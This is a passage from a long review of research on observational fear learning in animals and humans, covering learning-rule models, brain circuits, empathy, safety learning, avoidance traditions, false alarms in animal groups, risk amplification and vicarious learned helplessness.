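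A learned signal should also weaken if nothing bad follows it. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a learning rate of 0.2, a signal with a strength of 1 falls to about 0.33 after an observer sees five others freeze without being hurt itself. Church's rats responded less over time, but they may simply have got used to the other rat's distress.

The learned-signal account predicts little fear when another's distress has come to signal the observer's own safety. *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress* describes an experiment in which cues signaled whether a rat or its companion would receive the next shock. The rats froze no more during the companion's shock than on neutral trials, although they had been shocked themselves. This counts against automatic contagion but is not decisive, because when the companion was present, rats froze about as much on trials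 with their own shock as on trials with the companion's.

Evidence from the brain supports contagion. Han and colleagues injected the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) of experienced observers with muscimol, a drug that silences nerve cells. While the demonstrator received shocks, these rats froze 30% of the time, and rats injected with salt water froze 84% of the time. If observers were responding only to silence, the route from the auditory thalamus to the amygdala might have been enough without the ACC. The demonstrators also froze less when their observer had received muscimol, so the fear passed in both directions.

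Animals probably learn to fear some signs of distress in others and fear other signs innately. Learning best explains the response to a companion that has merely gone quiet, but it explains less well why mice and rats that have never been shocked react to a companion that is jumping and squealing. Atsak and colleagues suggest that some expressions of distress may frighten animals from birth, while laboratory animals that have never been shocked have still experienced other stresses, such as transport and handling. Those experiences could have taught them a little about what distress sounds like.

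Han and colleagues also show why either process would be useful. In their simulation, each animal receives a noisy signal of danger and freezes if the signal is strong enough. When each animal also took the other's freezing into account, both usually detected danger better, or at least no worse. Detection got worse only when the signal was very clear and the animals relied heavily on each other, because one could then stay frozen after the danger had passed.

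### An old memory brought back

An experienced observer might also freeze because the scene reminds it of its own shock. Terranova, Yokose and colleagues (2022), in *Hippocampal-amygdala memory circuits govern experience-dependent observational fear*, traced a circuit in mice that could explain this. The dorsal (upper) part of the hippocampus helps store the memory of the mouse's own shock in the basolateral amygdala (BLA). When a familiar mouse later receives shocks, cells in the ventral (lower) part respond and reactivate that memory. The observer's extra fear depended on the BLA cells that store the memory, but not on the ACC.

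This suggests a way to reconcile the experiments. According to Terranova and colleagues' 2023 paper, when an animal learns to fear a place by watching, the ACC sends the amygdala a signal that replaces the shock. An animal with its own painful memory may be able to react without that signal. In Allsop's experienced mice, the old memory could have driven the freezing while the ACC helped them learn the new cue. That would explain why silencing the connection from the ACC to the BLA weakened their memory of the cue but did not reduce their freezing as they watched.

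Han and colleagues' result fits less well, because their experienced rats did need the ACC to react. The rats saw stronger shocks, and the drug affected the whole region rather than one connection, but these differences do not clearly explain the disagreement.

Other experiments support the broader idea that another's fear can affect an animal's own memories. In *Social Synchronization of Conditioned Fear in Mice Requires Ventral Hippocampus Input to the Amygdala* (2022), mice learned separately to fear a tone, then synchronised their fear when they heard it in pairs. The synchrony depended on the same connection from the ventral hippocampus. Bownds (2021) summarises a study in which people and rats learned to fear a cue and then lost the fear. Watching another's fearful reaction brought the fear back, but only in the setting where they had seen that reaction.

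If an experienced observer freezes mostly because it remembers being hurt, its freezing is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. The animal may fear what happened to it earlier and learn little about what is hurting its companion. Allsop and colleagues' comparison with unrelated cues and shocks is valuable because it showed that their experienced observers had learned which tone to fear.

### How small a pain is enough

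The shocks an observer has received can be weaker or shorter than the ones it watches. Han's observers had received shocks of 0.8 mA and watched others receive 1.5 mA. In Atsak's experiment, the observers' shocks had lasted one second and the demonstrators' lasted five. Allsop's mice needed only one shock of their own to keep a memory of the cue. Marta Moita, who led the research on freezing, argues that after a single mild shock, a rat can learn about many other dangers by watching how its companions behave rather than first-hand.

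If so, the first injury need not come from the deadly hazard. In the opening example, a harmless fright early in life could prepare all hundred animals, and the expected toll would fall from 20 deaths back to below one. But these experiments did not test how small the observer's own shock could be and still work. They also used the same kind of pain for both animals, so it is uncertain how much a mild shock would help an observer understand a burn or a bite.

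Sanders and colleagues' results with swimming mice suggest that the kind of experience matters. The learned-signal account explains this by holding that the two animals must share a signal but need not have suffered the same injury. A rat that froze after a mild shock should therefore react to a companion that freezes at the sight of a fox. A mouse that had to swim had no reason to freeze, so it may not have learned what freezing means.

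The laboratory-reared monkeys learned to fear snakes by watching another monkey's terror, so an observer does not always need to have suffered the same injury. But these monkeys had presumably been hurt or frightened by other things, and they may have been predisposed to fear snakes, so the result does not show that an animal with no experience of pain could learn this way.

Some evidence suggests that observers need less prior experience of being hurt when the harm they watch is more visible, but it still comes mainly from comparisons between laboratories. A direct test would show naive observers others receiving shocks of several strengths, then measure the observers' fear of a cue the next day. Even so, more severe harm isn't always more visible. A poison that kills a rat hours later, or a trap that kills it instantly, may be deadlier than any shock in these experiments but give a bystander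 no freezing or squealing to learn from.

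## What human observers compute from another's pain, 2016–2026

The Rescorla–Wagner rule describes an animal that receives shocks itself, but it can also describe a person who watches someone else receive them. The observer sees a cue, expects a certain amount of harm to the demonstrator, sees what happens and corrects the expectation:

V ← V + α(u − V)

V is the cue's threat value, u is the outcome the observer sees, and α is the learning rate. The demonstrator's distress replaces the observer's own pain. With α at 0.3 and distress of strength 1 after every cue, V rises from 0 to 0.30, 0.51 and 0.66 over three trials. If the cue then appears without distress, u is 0 and V drops to 0.46.

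An experimenter can set the strength of a shock but not u, because the observer has to judge u from a wince or a jerk of the arm. In *Social learning of threat and safety*, Olsson, Pärnamets and colleagues (2018) therefore distinguish social learning from direct learning because social learning depends on how the learner processes social information.

Empathy would most naturally change u. For an observer who feels half as much of the demonstrator's distress, u is 0.5, and V rises to 0.15, 0.26 and 0.33 but never passes 0.5. Attention would more naturally change α. For a distracted observer with an α of 0.15, V rises to 0.15, 0.28 and 0.39 and keeps rising toward 1. After twelve observed shocks the two observers' values are far apart, at 0.49 and 0.86, but after four they are 0.38 and 0.48, so weak empathy is hard to distinguish from poor attention in a short experiment.

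Observers should also learn less from a wince they think is fake. *The causal role of affect sharing in driving vicarious fear learning* (Müllner-Huber, Anton-Boicuk and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment on this. People who were told that the shocks really hurt, and to attend to the demonstrator's distress, learned more fear than people who were told that the demonstrator was an actor faking pain. But the first group also had more reason to fear the shocks for themselves, so empathy may not explain the difference. Learning can also depend on whether the demonstrator belongs to the observer's racial group.

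### One network with two entrances

In *A common neural network differentially mediates direct and social fear learning*, the same participants learned about some cues from their own shocks and about others by watching another person. Olsson and colleagues report that one model best fitted participants' expectations in both cases. In this model, the learning rate α rises after a surprise and falls when outcomes become predictable, so people learn quickly about a cue whose outcomes have just changed.

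Both kinds of learning involved the amygdala, the ACC and the anterior (front) insula. The researchers then used dynamic causal modelling to compare possible models of how brain regions influence one another and find the one that best reproduced the scans. In that model, the shock signal entered the network through the amygdala when people received the shock themselves, and through the anterior insula when they watched someone else receive it.

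In mice, information about harm to another mouse reached the amygdala through the ACC, and researchers could test this by silencing that route. The human result depends on which diagrams of brain connections the researchers chose to compare, and nobody silenced the insula to see whether the learning failed.

### Blocking the brain's opioids

In direct learning, the brain's own opioids limit learning from a shock. They act in the amygdala and the midbrain's periaqueductal grey (PAG). Blocking their receptors makes animals and people respond more strongly to a painful event and learn more fear of the cue that predicts it.

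In *Endogenous opioids regulate social threat learning in humans* (2017), Jan Haaker and colleagues tested whether this also holds for observers. Their 43 participants took either 50 mg of naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, or a placebo. They then lay in a scanner and watched a demonstrator receive shocks 12 of the 24 times a certain colour appeared.

The amygdala responded more to the demonstrator's shocks in the naltrexone group than in the placebo group. The PAG's response to these shocks weakened during the session in the placebo group but not in the naltrexone group. A prediction error should weaken as the placebo group's response did. Since the colour led to a shock half the time, V should settle near 0.5, and the error at each shock should shrink from 1 to about 0.5. The drug apparently kept the shocks as effective for learning as they had been at the start.

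The evidence that people learned more fear is weaker. The groups' skin responses did not differ in a test immediately after the video. Three days later, when the drug had worn off, the naltrexone group distinguished more strongly between the dangerous and the safe colour, by about 0.6 standard deviations going by the reported test statistic. The p-value was 0.061 in the main analysis and 0.030 in a test that counted only a difference in the expected direction. People whose amygdala had responded more to the demonstrator's shocks also showed more fear three days later, but only in the naltrexone group (a correlation of 0.65, compared with −0.06 in the placebo group). It is therefore uncertain how much the amygdala's response contributes to the memory in people who have taken no drug.

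Results for first-hand learning are also mixed. *The Role of Mu-Opioids for Reward and Threat Processing in Humans* describes an experiment in which naloxone, another opioid blocker, modestly strengthened people's conditioned responses. But in *Naltrexone during pain conditioning*, Pontén, Fust and colleagues (2020) gave 30 people 50 mg of naltrexone or a placebo before the participants learned which cue went with stronger pain. The drug made no significant difference to how much the cues later changed their pain ratings.

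### Does it help to share the feeling?

Olsson and colleagues cite evidence that more empathic observers learn more fear by watching, and that people with strong psychopathic traits learn less. In *Physiological synchrony predicts observational threat learning in humans*, pairs of participants took turns as demonstrator and observer, and the demonstrator received real shocks rather than acting. Observers whose skin conductance rose and fell more closely with the demonstrator's later showed more fear of the cue. But close attention to the demonstrator could produce both the synchrony and the learning, so the result does not show that sharing the demonstrator's feeling caused the fear.

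Müllner-Huber and colleagues used hypnosis to try to change the feeling directly. They screened 410 psychology students for suggestibility, recruited from roughly the most suggestible third, and analysed results from 39. Each student watched two sets of videos of a man receiving four shocks. For one set, the hypnotist suggested that emotions could flow between people as if through an open window. For the other, the hypnotist suggested that a sheet of bullet-proof glass kept out other people's emotions. The hypnotist cancelled each suggestion before the students themselves saw the coloured squares.

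The suggestions clearly worked while the students were watching, since 28 of them felt tingling or similar sensations in their own bodies with the open window, compared with three behind the glass. They also learned more fear with the open window (p = 0.022). Behind the glass, their skin responses to the dangerous and safe colours did not differ significantly, but they remembered how many shocks had come with each colour equally well in both conditions. The suggestion seems to have affected their bodily fear but not their knowledge, much as amygdala damage does.

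The correlations don't support the obvious explanation, that sharing the man's distress raised u. Students whose responses to his pain increased more did not show a larger increase in learned fear (the correlation was −0.03). The students also looked more at his face with the open window, but this did not predict their learning either (−0.08). With 36 students, these analyses could have missed a modest relationship. The students also knew what the hypnotist wanted them to feel, which may have affected their responses in ways that ordinary empathy would not.

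A second experiment, reported in *The role of affect sharing in observational fear learning* (Müllner-Huber, Krug and colleagues, 2024), did not reproduce the main result. It used the same kind of suggestions with 37 students in a scanner. Reducing the shared feeling again weakened the response to the demonstrator's pain, this time in the left insula as well as the skin. But in the later test, learned fear did not differ on any physiological measure. The researchers suggest that general anxiety during the test may have interfered. It remains plausible that sharing a feeling strengthens the fear an observer learns, but the direct evidence is one positive experiment and one negative one.

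### When someone says that the danger has moved

Words can change a cue's threat value without any new outcome. Lauren Atlas and colleagues added a second kind of update to the learning rule to account for this in *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex* (2016). Participants saw two pictures, one of which was followed by a shock about a third of the time. The pictures swapped roles three times. The experimenters told one group about each swap as it happened, while the other group had to learn of it from the shocks.

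For the instructed group, the model swaps the two pictures' values at each announcement, to a degree set by a number ρ between 0 (no effect) and 1 (a complete swap). The best estimate of ρ for the group as a whole was 0.94. If the dangerous picture had a value of 0.6 and the safe one 0, this would leave the old danger at about 0.03 and raise the new one to about 0.57. Fitting each person separately gave a lower average of 0.69 and a wide spread, so the announcement changed some people's bodily responses much less than others'.

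Skin responses switched before any shock had confirmed the news, as did activity in the striatum, a region involved in learning from rewards and punishments, and in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. The right amygdala kept responding more to the picture that had been dangerous, and changed only after further shocks. In an exploratory analysis, the people with the lowest ρ also had the largest lingering difference in the amygdala.

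The main analyses covered only the 20 people in each group who had shown clear learning before the first swap, but the results for all 68 were similar. The results suggest that telling someone a danger has passed can quickly reduce their sweating while part of the fear circuit keeps responding to the old cue as if it were dangerous. The experiment did not include people who had learned by watching. The amygdala is also active during observation, so it may keep responding to an observed danger in the same way, but that is a guess.

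### Learning from others that something is safe

Armita Golkar and colleagues have studied the reverse case, in which a demonstrator meets a feared cue and nothing happens. In their experiment, mentioned earlier, watching reduced fear more than direct exposure did. Olsson and colleagues explain that this advantage appeared in a reinstatement test, which checks whether an apparently extinguished fear can return.

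The simple update rule doesn't explain the advantage or why such a test is needed. It sets u = 0 for a safe outcome, whoever meets the cue, and after V has fallen, V rises again only if there is new harm. But fears often return without it, probably because extinction leaves the old memory in place and adds a competing memory of safety. It is still unclear whether watching someone else stay calm builds a stronger safety memory or weakens the original fear memory.

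In a 2016 brain-scanning experiment, researchers found the same advantage and looked for its source in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobe that helps suppress extinguished fears. Activity there rose for the cue that still led to shocks but not for the one that had become safe, which is nearly the opposite of what the region's usual role would suggest. The researchers proposed that the region tracks how the cues compare with each other.

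Watching a calm demonstrator first can also prevent fear, as it did in Mineka and Cook's monkeys. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* (Albert, Benke and Melzig, 2026) describes a human version by Golkar and Olsson. People first watched a demonstrator see two cues without shocks. When they later watched shocks follow one of the cues, their skin responses showed no sign that they had learned to fear it.

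Being in the situation together may also help. In *Shared safety prevents the recovery of learned threat*, Golkar, Espinosa and colleagues put pairs of participants through fear learning, extinction and a recovery test, and varied whether participants could learn about safety from their own exposure to the cue. Sharing the experience of safety kept the fear from coming back.

### Does borrowed fear change what people do?

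In *Social threat learning transfers to decision making in humans*, Lindström, Golkar and colleagues (2019) ran three experiments with 120 people to test whether fears learned from others affect later decisions. Fears learned by watching and fears learned from words both strongly influenced what people chose. They led to good decisions when the information was still accurate and bad ones when it was out of date. The researchers call the influence surprisingly inflexible.

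The update rule suggests one way an outdated fear could persist. Suppose an observer has seen three shocks follow option A, so A's value is 0.66 and B's is 0. The danger then moves to B. The observer keeps choosing B and, at the same learning rate, must receive three shocks before the two options look equally bad. A's value stays at 0.66 during this time because the observer never tries it. Fears learned first-hand can persist for the same reason, and Lindström and colleagues note that these can also help or harm, depending on whether they are still accurate.

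Watching others and being told about a threat seemed to affect decisions through different learning mechanisms. These may reflect different brain systems, but Karolinska Institutet (2019), where several of the researchers work, points out that the study did not measure brain activity. Kang (2025) later found that activity in the periaqueductal gray (PAG) while people watched was linked to how much weight they gave the observed threat in later choices.

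Selbing, Sandberg and colleagues report in *The Transfer of Social Threat Learning to Decision Making* that learning a fear from others can still influence choices after the fear itself has been extinguished.

Some people will also make an extra effort to avoid a cue they have only seen harm others. In *Observational threat learning influences costly avoidance behaviour in healthy humans* (Mueller, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), 89 people watched a demonstrator online and crossed a grid on their screens the next day. They could go through a door in the dangerous colour or take at least one extra step to use a door in the safe colour. On the first of 20 crossings, 52% used only the safe door and 32% used only the dangerous one, while most of the others tried both. Thirteen people avoided the dangerous door every time, and six never did.

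People who felt more discomfort at the dangerous colour avoided its door more often, but ratings of fear and of physical arousal did not predict the choice. More people used the dangerous door when the whole route was longer. Avoiding that door took only an extra click or so, and neither door led to anything painful, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much people would give up to avoid a serious danger.

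### Pain that comes without warning

In all these experiments, a cue signalled to the observer when harm might come. Knobloch, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving temporal threat uncertainty by observational learning*, tested whether people can also learn from others that a situation is dangerous when the timing of the harm is unpredictable. Observers watched a man with a cuff on his arm, supposedly trying out a precise but painful way to measure blood pressure. On a screen in front of him, a slider crossed one of three bars, each with a coloured section. Painful heat came as the slider crossed the coloured section of one bar, at varying moments with another, and never with the third.

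The observers then faced the bars themselves and rated how strongly they expected pain, from −100 (certain of no pain) to 100 (certain of pain). The 20 people in the first experiment knew they would feel nothing and rated what they would expect if they wore the cuff. The 23 in the second lay in a scanner wearing an identical cuff and believed it might do something unpleasant. The table gives the average rise in expectation between the start of a bar and its coloured section.

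| What the observers had seen | First experiment, after watching | Second experiment, before watching | Second experiment, after watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain at the coloured section | 117 | 56 | 83 |
| Pain at varying moments | 91 | 32 | 55 |
| No pain | 48 | 48 | 24 |

In both experiments, the rise was significantly larger for the two painful bars than for the painless one. The difference between predictable and unpredictable pain just missed significance in the first experiment (p = 0.06) and reached it in the second (p = 0.01). But the second group's ratings already differed by 24 points before they watched anything, and by 28 afterwards. The experiments are therefore good evidence that observers learned which bars were painful, but only weak evidence that they learned which pain was predictable.

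The videos may partly explain this. In the unpredictable condition, the man's pain overlapped with the coloured section for about 3.7 seconds on average, compared with about 5 seconds in the predictable one, so observers who expected pain at that section in both conditions were largely right.

In the scans, the right hippocampus responded more to the demonstrator's pain when it was predictable than when it was not. The amygdala's response to the predictive section declined over the trials, as it might if observers had less left to learn. During the later test, activity in the right anterior insula followed the pattern of observers' expectations. But no region the researchers had chosen in advance responded more strongly, on average, to the predictive section than to the unpredictive one. Only 13 people had usable skin conductance recordings, so the experiments show what observers expected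 but not whether their bodies showed fear.

### Watching someone struggle to breathe

Albert and colleagues studied breathlessness, a danger that comes from inside the body. They assigned 74 people to watch one of three videos. In two of them, a man became short of breath 9 of the 12 times a certain shape appeared. In one he looked anxious and moved his hand towards his chest and throat, and in the other he noticed the sensation but stayed calm. The third video showed the same shapes in front of an empty seat. Everyone then did the procedure themselves, breathing through a device that made it hard to inhale.

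People who had watched either man began with a better idea of which shape was dangerous. Compared with the control group, they expected breathlessness less when the safe shape appeared but no more when the dangerous one did, so watching had mostly taught them when they could relax. The control group had caught up by the last third of the training. It may have started slowly partly because its members had already seen both shapes many times with no consequence.

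The two groups of observers thought the man's breathlessness was about equally intense, but those who saw him frightened thought it was more unpleasant. The two groups expected breathlessness about equally often with the dangerous shape. A single threat value can't represent this well, because it combines how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be.

In the main analyses, what people had watched made no difference to their skin conductance or to how hard they blinked at sudden noises while they learned from their own breathlessness. All three groups learned, and their fear later faded in much the same way. A planned exploratory analysis left out the control group and compared people who had seen the frightened man with people who had seen the calm man. Only the first group blinked harder during the dangerous shape than during the safe one (p = 0.048 for the difference between the groups).

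This might mean that the frightened man primed his observers to learn fear, or that the calm man reassured his. The calm man's reaction may also have been ambiguous and left his observers wary of both shapes, since they blinked harder during either shape than during the pauses. If his calm had protected them, they should have shown less bodily fear than people who watched an empty seat, but the main analyses found no such difference.

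## False alarms, spreading fear and group bias, 2004–2026

Mistaken fears can last longer than mistaken confidence, because people stay away from what they fear and never find out that it is safe. Someone who wrongly believes that a dangerous thing is safe will probably come across it sooner or later and learn otherwise. This persistence is a particular problem for fears learned from others, because the learner may have no experience of their own to set against them.

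In the earlier example, an observer who had seen three shocks avoided the option, so the threat value stayed at 0.66. Four safe encounters would have lowered it to 0.16. That would take four days for a person who meets the feared thing every day and four years for one who meets it once a year.

Avoidance can also reinforce itself. When people take precautions against a harm they expect and the harm doesn't come, they feel relieved, and the precaution seems to have worked. A villager who never eats a harmless berry and never falls ill may think avoiding the berry prevented illness.

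### A tradition of avoiding nothing

Lindström and Olsson (2015), in *Mechanisms of social avoidance learning*, showed that relief and copying together can produce a lasting tradition of pointless avoidance. They simulated 100 agents that chose repeatedly between two actions, A and B. Each agent first watched another make 20 choices, then made 20 of its own, and inexperienced agents gradually replaced the old ones. The agents tended to copy what they saw and treated the absence of punishment as a reward. Traditions formed and survived whether punishment was common, rare (for example, a 0.5% risk for choosing B) or absent.

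The researchers then tested people, as described in Karolinska Institutet's *Psychological explanation to how traditions are created* (2015). They gave participants a sample shock and told them that choosing the wrong one of two pictures would bring another. Participants watched a video of someone who chose picture A every time, but the video did not show what happened after each choice. Participants then chose A more than 95% of the time, although neither picture ever led to a shock. When the researchers offered a chance to win cinema tickets instead of threatening a shock, people chose A only about 60% of the time.

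Nothing happened after a choice in either experiment. People avoiding a shock saw this as a success and had no reason to try B, while people hoping for a reward saw it as a failure and had a reason to switch. Copying also fell below 70% when the experimenters gave shocks at random, since choosing A no longer seemed to work.

In the last experiment, ten people watched the original video, ten more each watched one of those ten, and so on for five generations. The fifth generation still chose A 95% of the time.

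These participants copied a choice without ever seeing anyone punished, and their fear came from what the experimenters had told them. They also lost nothing by choosing A, so copying was sensible. The experiment does not show that people would keep avoiding an option if avoiding it meant losing something.

Traditions can also last without any threat. *Fishy culture in a changing world* describes an experiment in which researchers trained guppies to take one of two routes to food, then gradually replaced them with untrained fish. Guppies are strongly inclined to swim with their group, so the newcomers learned the route by following the others.

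For a group to stop avoiding something harmless, someone has to try it where others can see. Watching a calm demonstrator reduces fear without any risk to the observer, but the observer has to take the demonstrator seriously. Selbing found that people learned less from a demonstrator whom the experimenters had described as unskilled, even if the demonstrator was actually good at the task, probably because they paid less attention. A group may therefore keep avoiding a harmless berry even after watching someone they consider foolish eat it safely for years.

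### Whether to flee when a neighbour flees

An animal that sees its neighbour bolt has to decide at once whether to follow. Suppose danger is present 1% of the time, and a neighbour flees in 90% of the dangerous moments and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 moments, 10 are dangerous and 990 are safe. The neighbour flees in 9 of the dangerous moments and 99 of the safe ones, so the chance that a flight signals real danger is

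9 / (9 + 99) = 1/12, or about 8%

More than nine in ten of these alarms are false, but an animal can still do better by fleeing at every one. If one alarm in 12 is real, fleeing always does harm c but saves the animal, and staying does harm L when the danger is real, then staying does an average harm of L/12. The animal does better to flee whenever L is more than 12 times c. Being eaten is much more than 12 times as bad as losing a few mouthfuls of food, so an animal that flees from almost nothing may be behaving sensibly.

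Seeing a second neighbour flee would make the evidence much stronger if its flight was independent of the first. Two independent neighbours would both flee in 81% of dangerous moments and 1% of safe ones, which raises the chance of real danger to 45%. But if the second neighbour fled only because the first one did, its flight adds no information. A whole flock can take off because of one bird's mistake, and a bird in the middle of the flock cannot easily tell when this has happened.

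False alarms are common in nature. Gray and Webster (2023), in *False alarms and information transmission in grouping animals*, collected these figures for birds:

| Species | Behaviour counted | Share of alarms that were false | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greylag goose | Moving from land to water | Over 50% | 0.76 |
| Guianan cock-of-the-rock | Taking flight | 73.6% | 0.32 |
| Redshank | Taking flight | Over 75% | 2 |
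| Semipalmated sandpiper | Taking flight | Over 75% | 60 |
| Willow tit | Alarm calls | 81% | Not available |

The costs can be considerable. A false alarm kept greylag geese from feeding for 19 minutes on average.

If animals weigh the two kinds of error, they should raise fewer false alarms when fleeing takes more effort and more when an attack would probably succeed. Both predictions have some support. Semipalmated sandpipers can double their weight in the 10 to 14 days before they migrate, which makes flying take more effort. They raised fewer false alarms later in this period. Willow tits have little chance of escaping their main predators, which attack from ambush, and they call at most large flying objects, including aeroplanes.

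An alarm can also be true for one animal and false for another. Crows and their relatives endanger young willow tits but not adults, so an adult that flees at a youngster's call may waste time even though the youngster was right about the danger to itself.

### How animals keep false alarms from spreading

Gray and Webster describe experiments in which ground squirrels, marmots, magpies and vervet monkeys responded less to individuals whose earlier alarm calls had been unreliable. Marmots also responded more when they heard several callers at once. In other species, an animal becomes much more likely to flee once a certain number of its neighbours have fled, which biologists call a quorum response. A quorum reduces false alarms, but the animal also misses more real dangers. In the example above, an animal that waits for both neighbours to flee misses 19% of real dangers instead of 10%.

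Learning whom to believe takes time, and it doesn't work in a crowd of strangers. In *Wild animals suppress the spread of socially transmitted misinformation*, Fahimipour, Gil and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in mixed groups of fish feeding on a coral reef in French Polynesia. They filmed the fish from above and reconstructed what each one could see. About every 7.7 minutes, a fish fled with no predator near, often because another fish had charged at it. The fish that was charged had good reason to flee, but any bystander that also fled was reacting to a false alarm.

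Most of these alarms went no further than the first fish. The amount of movement that a fish could see varied more than tenfold with crowding, but alarms did not spread further in crowded groups. This was hard to explain with the usual models, in which an animal adds up or averages what its neighbours do. A different model predicted much better which fish would flee:

response = u / (γ + m)

Here u is the movement the fish sees now, m is a fading memory of the movement it has seen recently, and γ is a constant. If γ is 1, a burst of movement of size 8 produces a response of 8 after a quiet spell (m = 0) but only 1 after a busy one (m = 7). The fish therefore reacts to movement that is unusual for its surroundings. In the researchers' simulations, fish that followed this rule rarely fell for false alarms, however common these were, while fish that followed the simpler contagion rules fell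 for nearly all of them once false alarms were frequent.

None of the filmed alarms involved a predator, so the study could not measure the downside of this protection. A fish in a busy group should also respond less when its neighbours flee from a real threat. But according to *The case against efficiency*, real alarms can set whole schools moving, while false ones rarely spread beyond a few individuals. Perhaps a real predator causes a bigger commotion, or more fish see it directly.

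### Messages passed along a chain

People usually hear about dangers in words, and words change as they pass from one person to the next. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied this with chains of ten people. The first person read about the benefits and harms of a controversial antibacterial agent and told the second, who told the third, and so on. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and differed between chains. People's judgments of the risk were preserved better than the facts, because each person adjusted the message to fit what they already thought. The researchers' simulations suggested that a slight shared bias could become extreme in this way, even if the original message contradicted it.

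*Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) compared a topic people dread, nuclear power, with a less frightening one, food additives. The first person in each chain of people received balanced information and passed it on. The more often the message was passed on, the more negative statements it contained, especially when it was about nuclear power. Showing the original information to some people later in the chains did not remove this bias. People who knew more about the subject were less affected.

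The balanced information failed, which suggests that official corrections may fail too, since they typically reach people after the rumour does. But the participants had no decision to make and faced no consequences for sounding alarmed, which may have made it easier for them to exaggerate.

Reassurance can spread faster than fear. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, people in networks could signal safety or danger to one another while deciding whether to evacuate from a mock disaster. Safe signals spread significantly faster than danger signals, and whether they were true had no detectable effect on their speed. In groups of 20 where one person knew the disaster was coming, false reassurance still reached about 40% of the group within ten seconds.

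The tasks were different, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of the chain experiments. The chains tested which parts of a long message people remember and repeat, and alarming details are memorable. In the networks, people had seconds to decide what to signal, and most of them had no information about any danger. Someone who has noticed no danger may report that all is well, and others may then repeat that report as if it were evidence.

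### Driving instead of flying after September 11

Fleeing one danger can expose a person to another, a risk the alarm calculation left out. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans avoided flying, although nearly all of them had only watched the attacks on television or heard about them. Driving the same distance is more dangerous. Gerd Gigerenzer (2004), in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with those in earlier years. He estimated that about 350 more people had died than expected, more than the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes. In 2006 he estimated about 1,500 extra deaths over the twelve months after the attacks.

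The estimate depends heavily on how many deaths were expected otherwise. More than 42,000 people died on American roads in 2001, or over 10,000 in a typical three months, so 350 deaths is a difference of about 3%. A slightly different assumption about the trend, the weather or the economy could make that difference much larger or remove it.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. Su and colleagues (2009) found the increase in fatal crashes mainly in the Northeast, near the attacks, along with more driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs. They suggested that stress had made people drive worse. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) replied by comparing states. Deaths had risen most where driving had risen most, and driving had risen most in states with more highways and cars per person. Closeness to New York mattered too, but less. This supports the original explanation, though stress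 may well have contributed. Neither team could identify which drivers would otherwise have flown.

People eventually went back to flying. This kind of avoidance is easier to correct than a private phobia because people who stay home can see millions of others land safely.

### Fear that spreads to similar things

A learner who sees a snake bite someone needs to generalize and fear other snakes too. This becomes overgeneralization when the fear spreads to things that are safe. For example, Gray and Webster report that bumblebees that have met camouflaged spiders on flowers later reject more flowers without spiders.

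People also generalize avoidance learned from others. In *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance*, participants first learned which of two cues signaled a shock. Some then heard that a simple response would cancel the shock, and others watched a film of someone making that response. When they later saw cues that resembled the dangerous one to different degrees, both groups also avoided the similar ones, to a comparable extent.

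Selbing tested whether an anxious demonstrator makes this worse by looking afraid of everything. The demonstrators seemed equally anxious before both cues, although only one cue led to a shock. Observers still distinguished the dangerous cue from the safe one as well as observers of a calmer demonstrator did. However, they could also see which cue the shocks followed, while a child with a nervous parent often sees only the nervousness.

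Vincent, Aguilar-Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *An amygdala-cortical circuit for encoding generalized fear memories*, traced part of the brain mechanism in mice that received shocks themselves. After five strong shocks in one chamber, mice froze there the next day and somewhat in a new chamber. Mice given three weaker shocks froze less in the new chamber.

The researchers then silenced the cells that connect the basolateral amygdala (BLA) to the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) while mice received the strong shocks. These 11 mice later froze less in the new chamber than 13 controls did, but just as much in the original one. Activating the same cells during weak shocks made mice afraid of the new chamber as well. The connection therefore seems to help store a general sense of danger, separately from the memory of the particular place. The activation result is less certain because it came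 from only six mice in each group (p = 0.041) and the researchers knew which mice were in which group.

Observational fear learning depends on the same two regions, but mainly on the connection in the other direction, from the ACC to the BLA. This study did not test whether watching severe harm also produces an overly general fear, and the observer mice in earlier experiments did not freeze in unfamiliar chambers.

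### Giving up after watching others suffer

In the 1960s, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier found that dogs that had received inescapable shocks often failed to escape later ones, even when they easily could have. Psychologists call this learned helplessness. If observers can acquire it too, watching others suffer may make them worse at protecting themselves.

Patel, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Vicarious learned helplessness*, tested this in mice. All the mice first had one session of mild shocks. Then, for 40 minutes a day over seven days, observers watched through a transparent wall with small holes as demonstrators received shocks they could not escape. Each observer also spent the night next to that day's demonstrator, behind another partition. Control mice went through the same routine without shocks. In the final test, every mouse received 20 mild shocks, and a door opened two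 seconds into each one. The table gives the average number of times the mice escaped.

| Group | Females | Males |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 19.5 | 20.0 |
| Observers | 11.2 | 14.6 |
| Demonstrators | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Observers were much more likely than controls to fail to escape, though they did far better than the demonstrators. They also had raised levels of the stress hormone corticosterone.

These mice may have failed to escape because they were afraid of the apparatus, not because they had learned that escape was useless. They were tested where they had watched the shocks, so they may have frozen instead of running through the door. Studies of helplessness usually deal with this by including animals that receive the same shocks but can stop them. The equivalent here would be observers that watched a demonstrator escape. If they escaped normally in the test, then watching shocks that could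 not be escaped would be the likely cause of the other observers' failure. The nights spent beside a distressed mouse could also explain some of the effect. Because the observers had also received mild shocks earlier, it is unclear whether mice that had never been hurt would react in the same way.

### Fear of other groups

People can also overgeneralize from one person to a whole group. A seminar abstract on World Wide, a site that lists scientific talks, describes several studies in which bad first encounters with some members of a group led people to avoid the entire group. This avoidance preserved the stereotype because it kept people from meeting the members who would prove them wrong.

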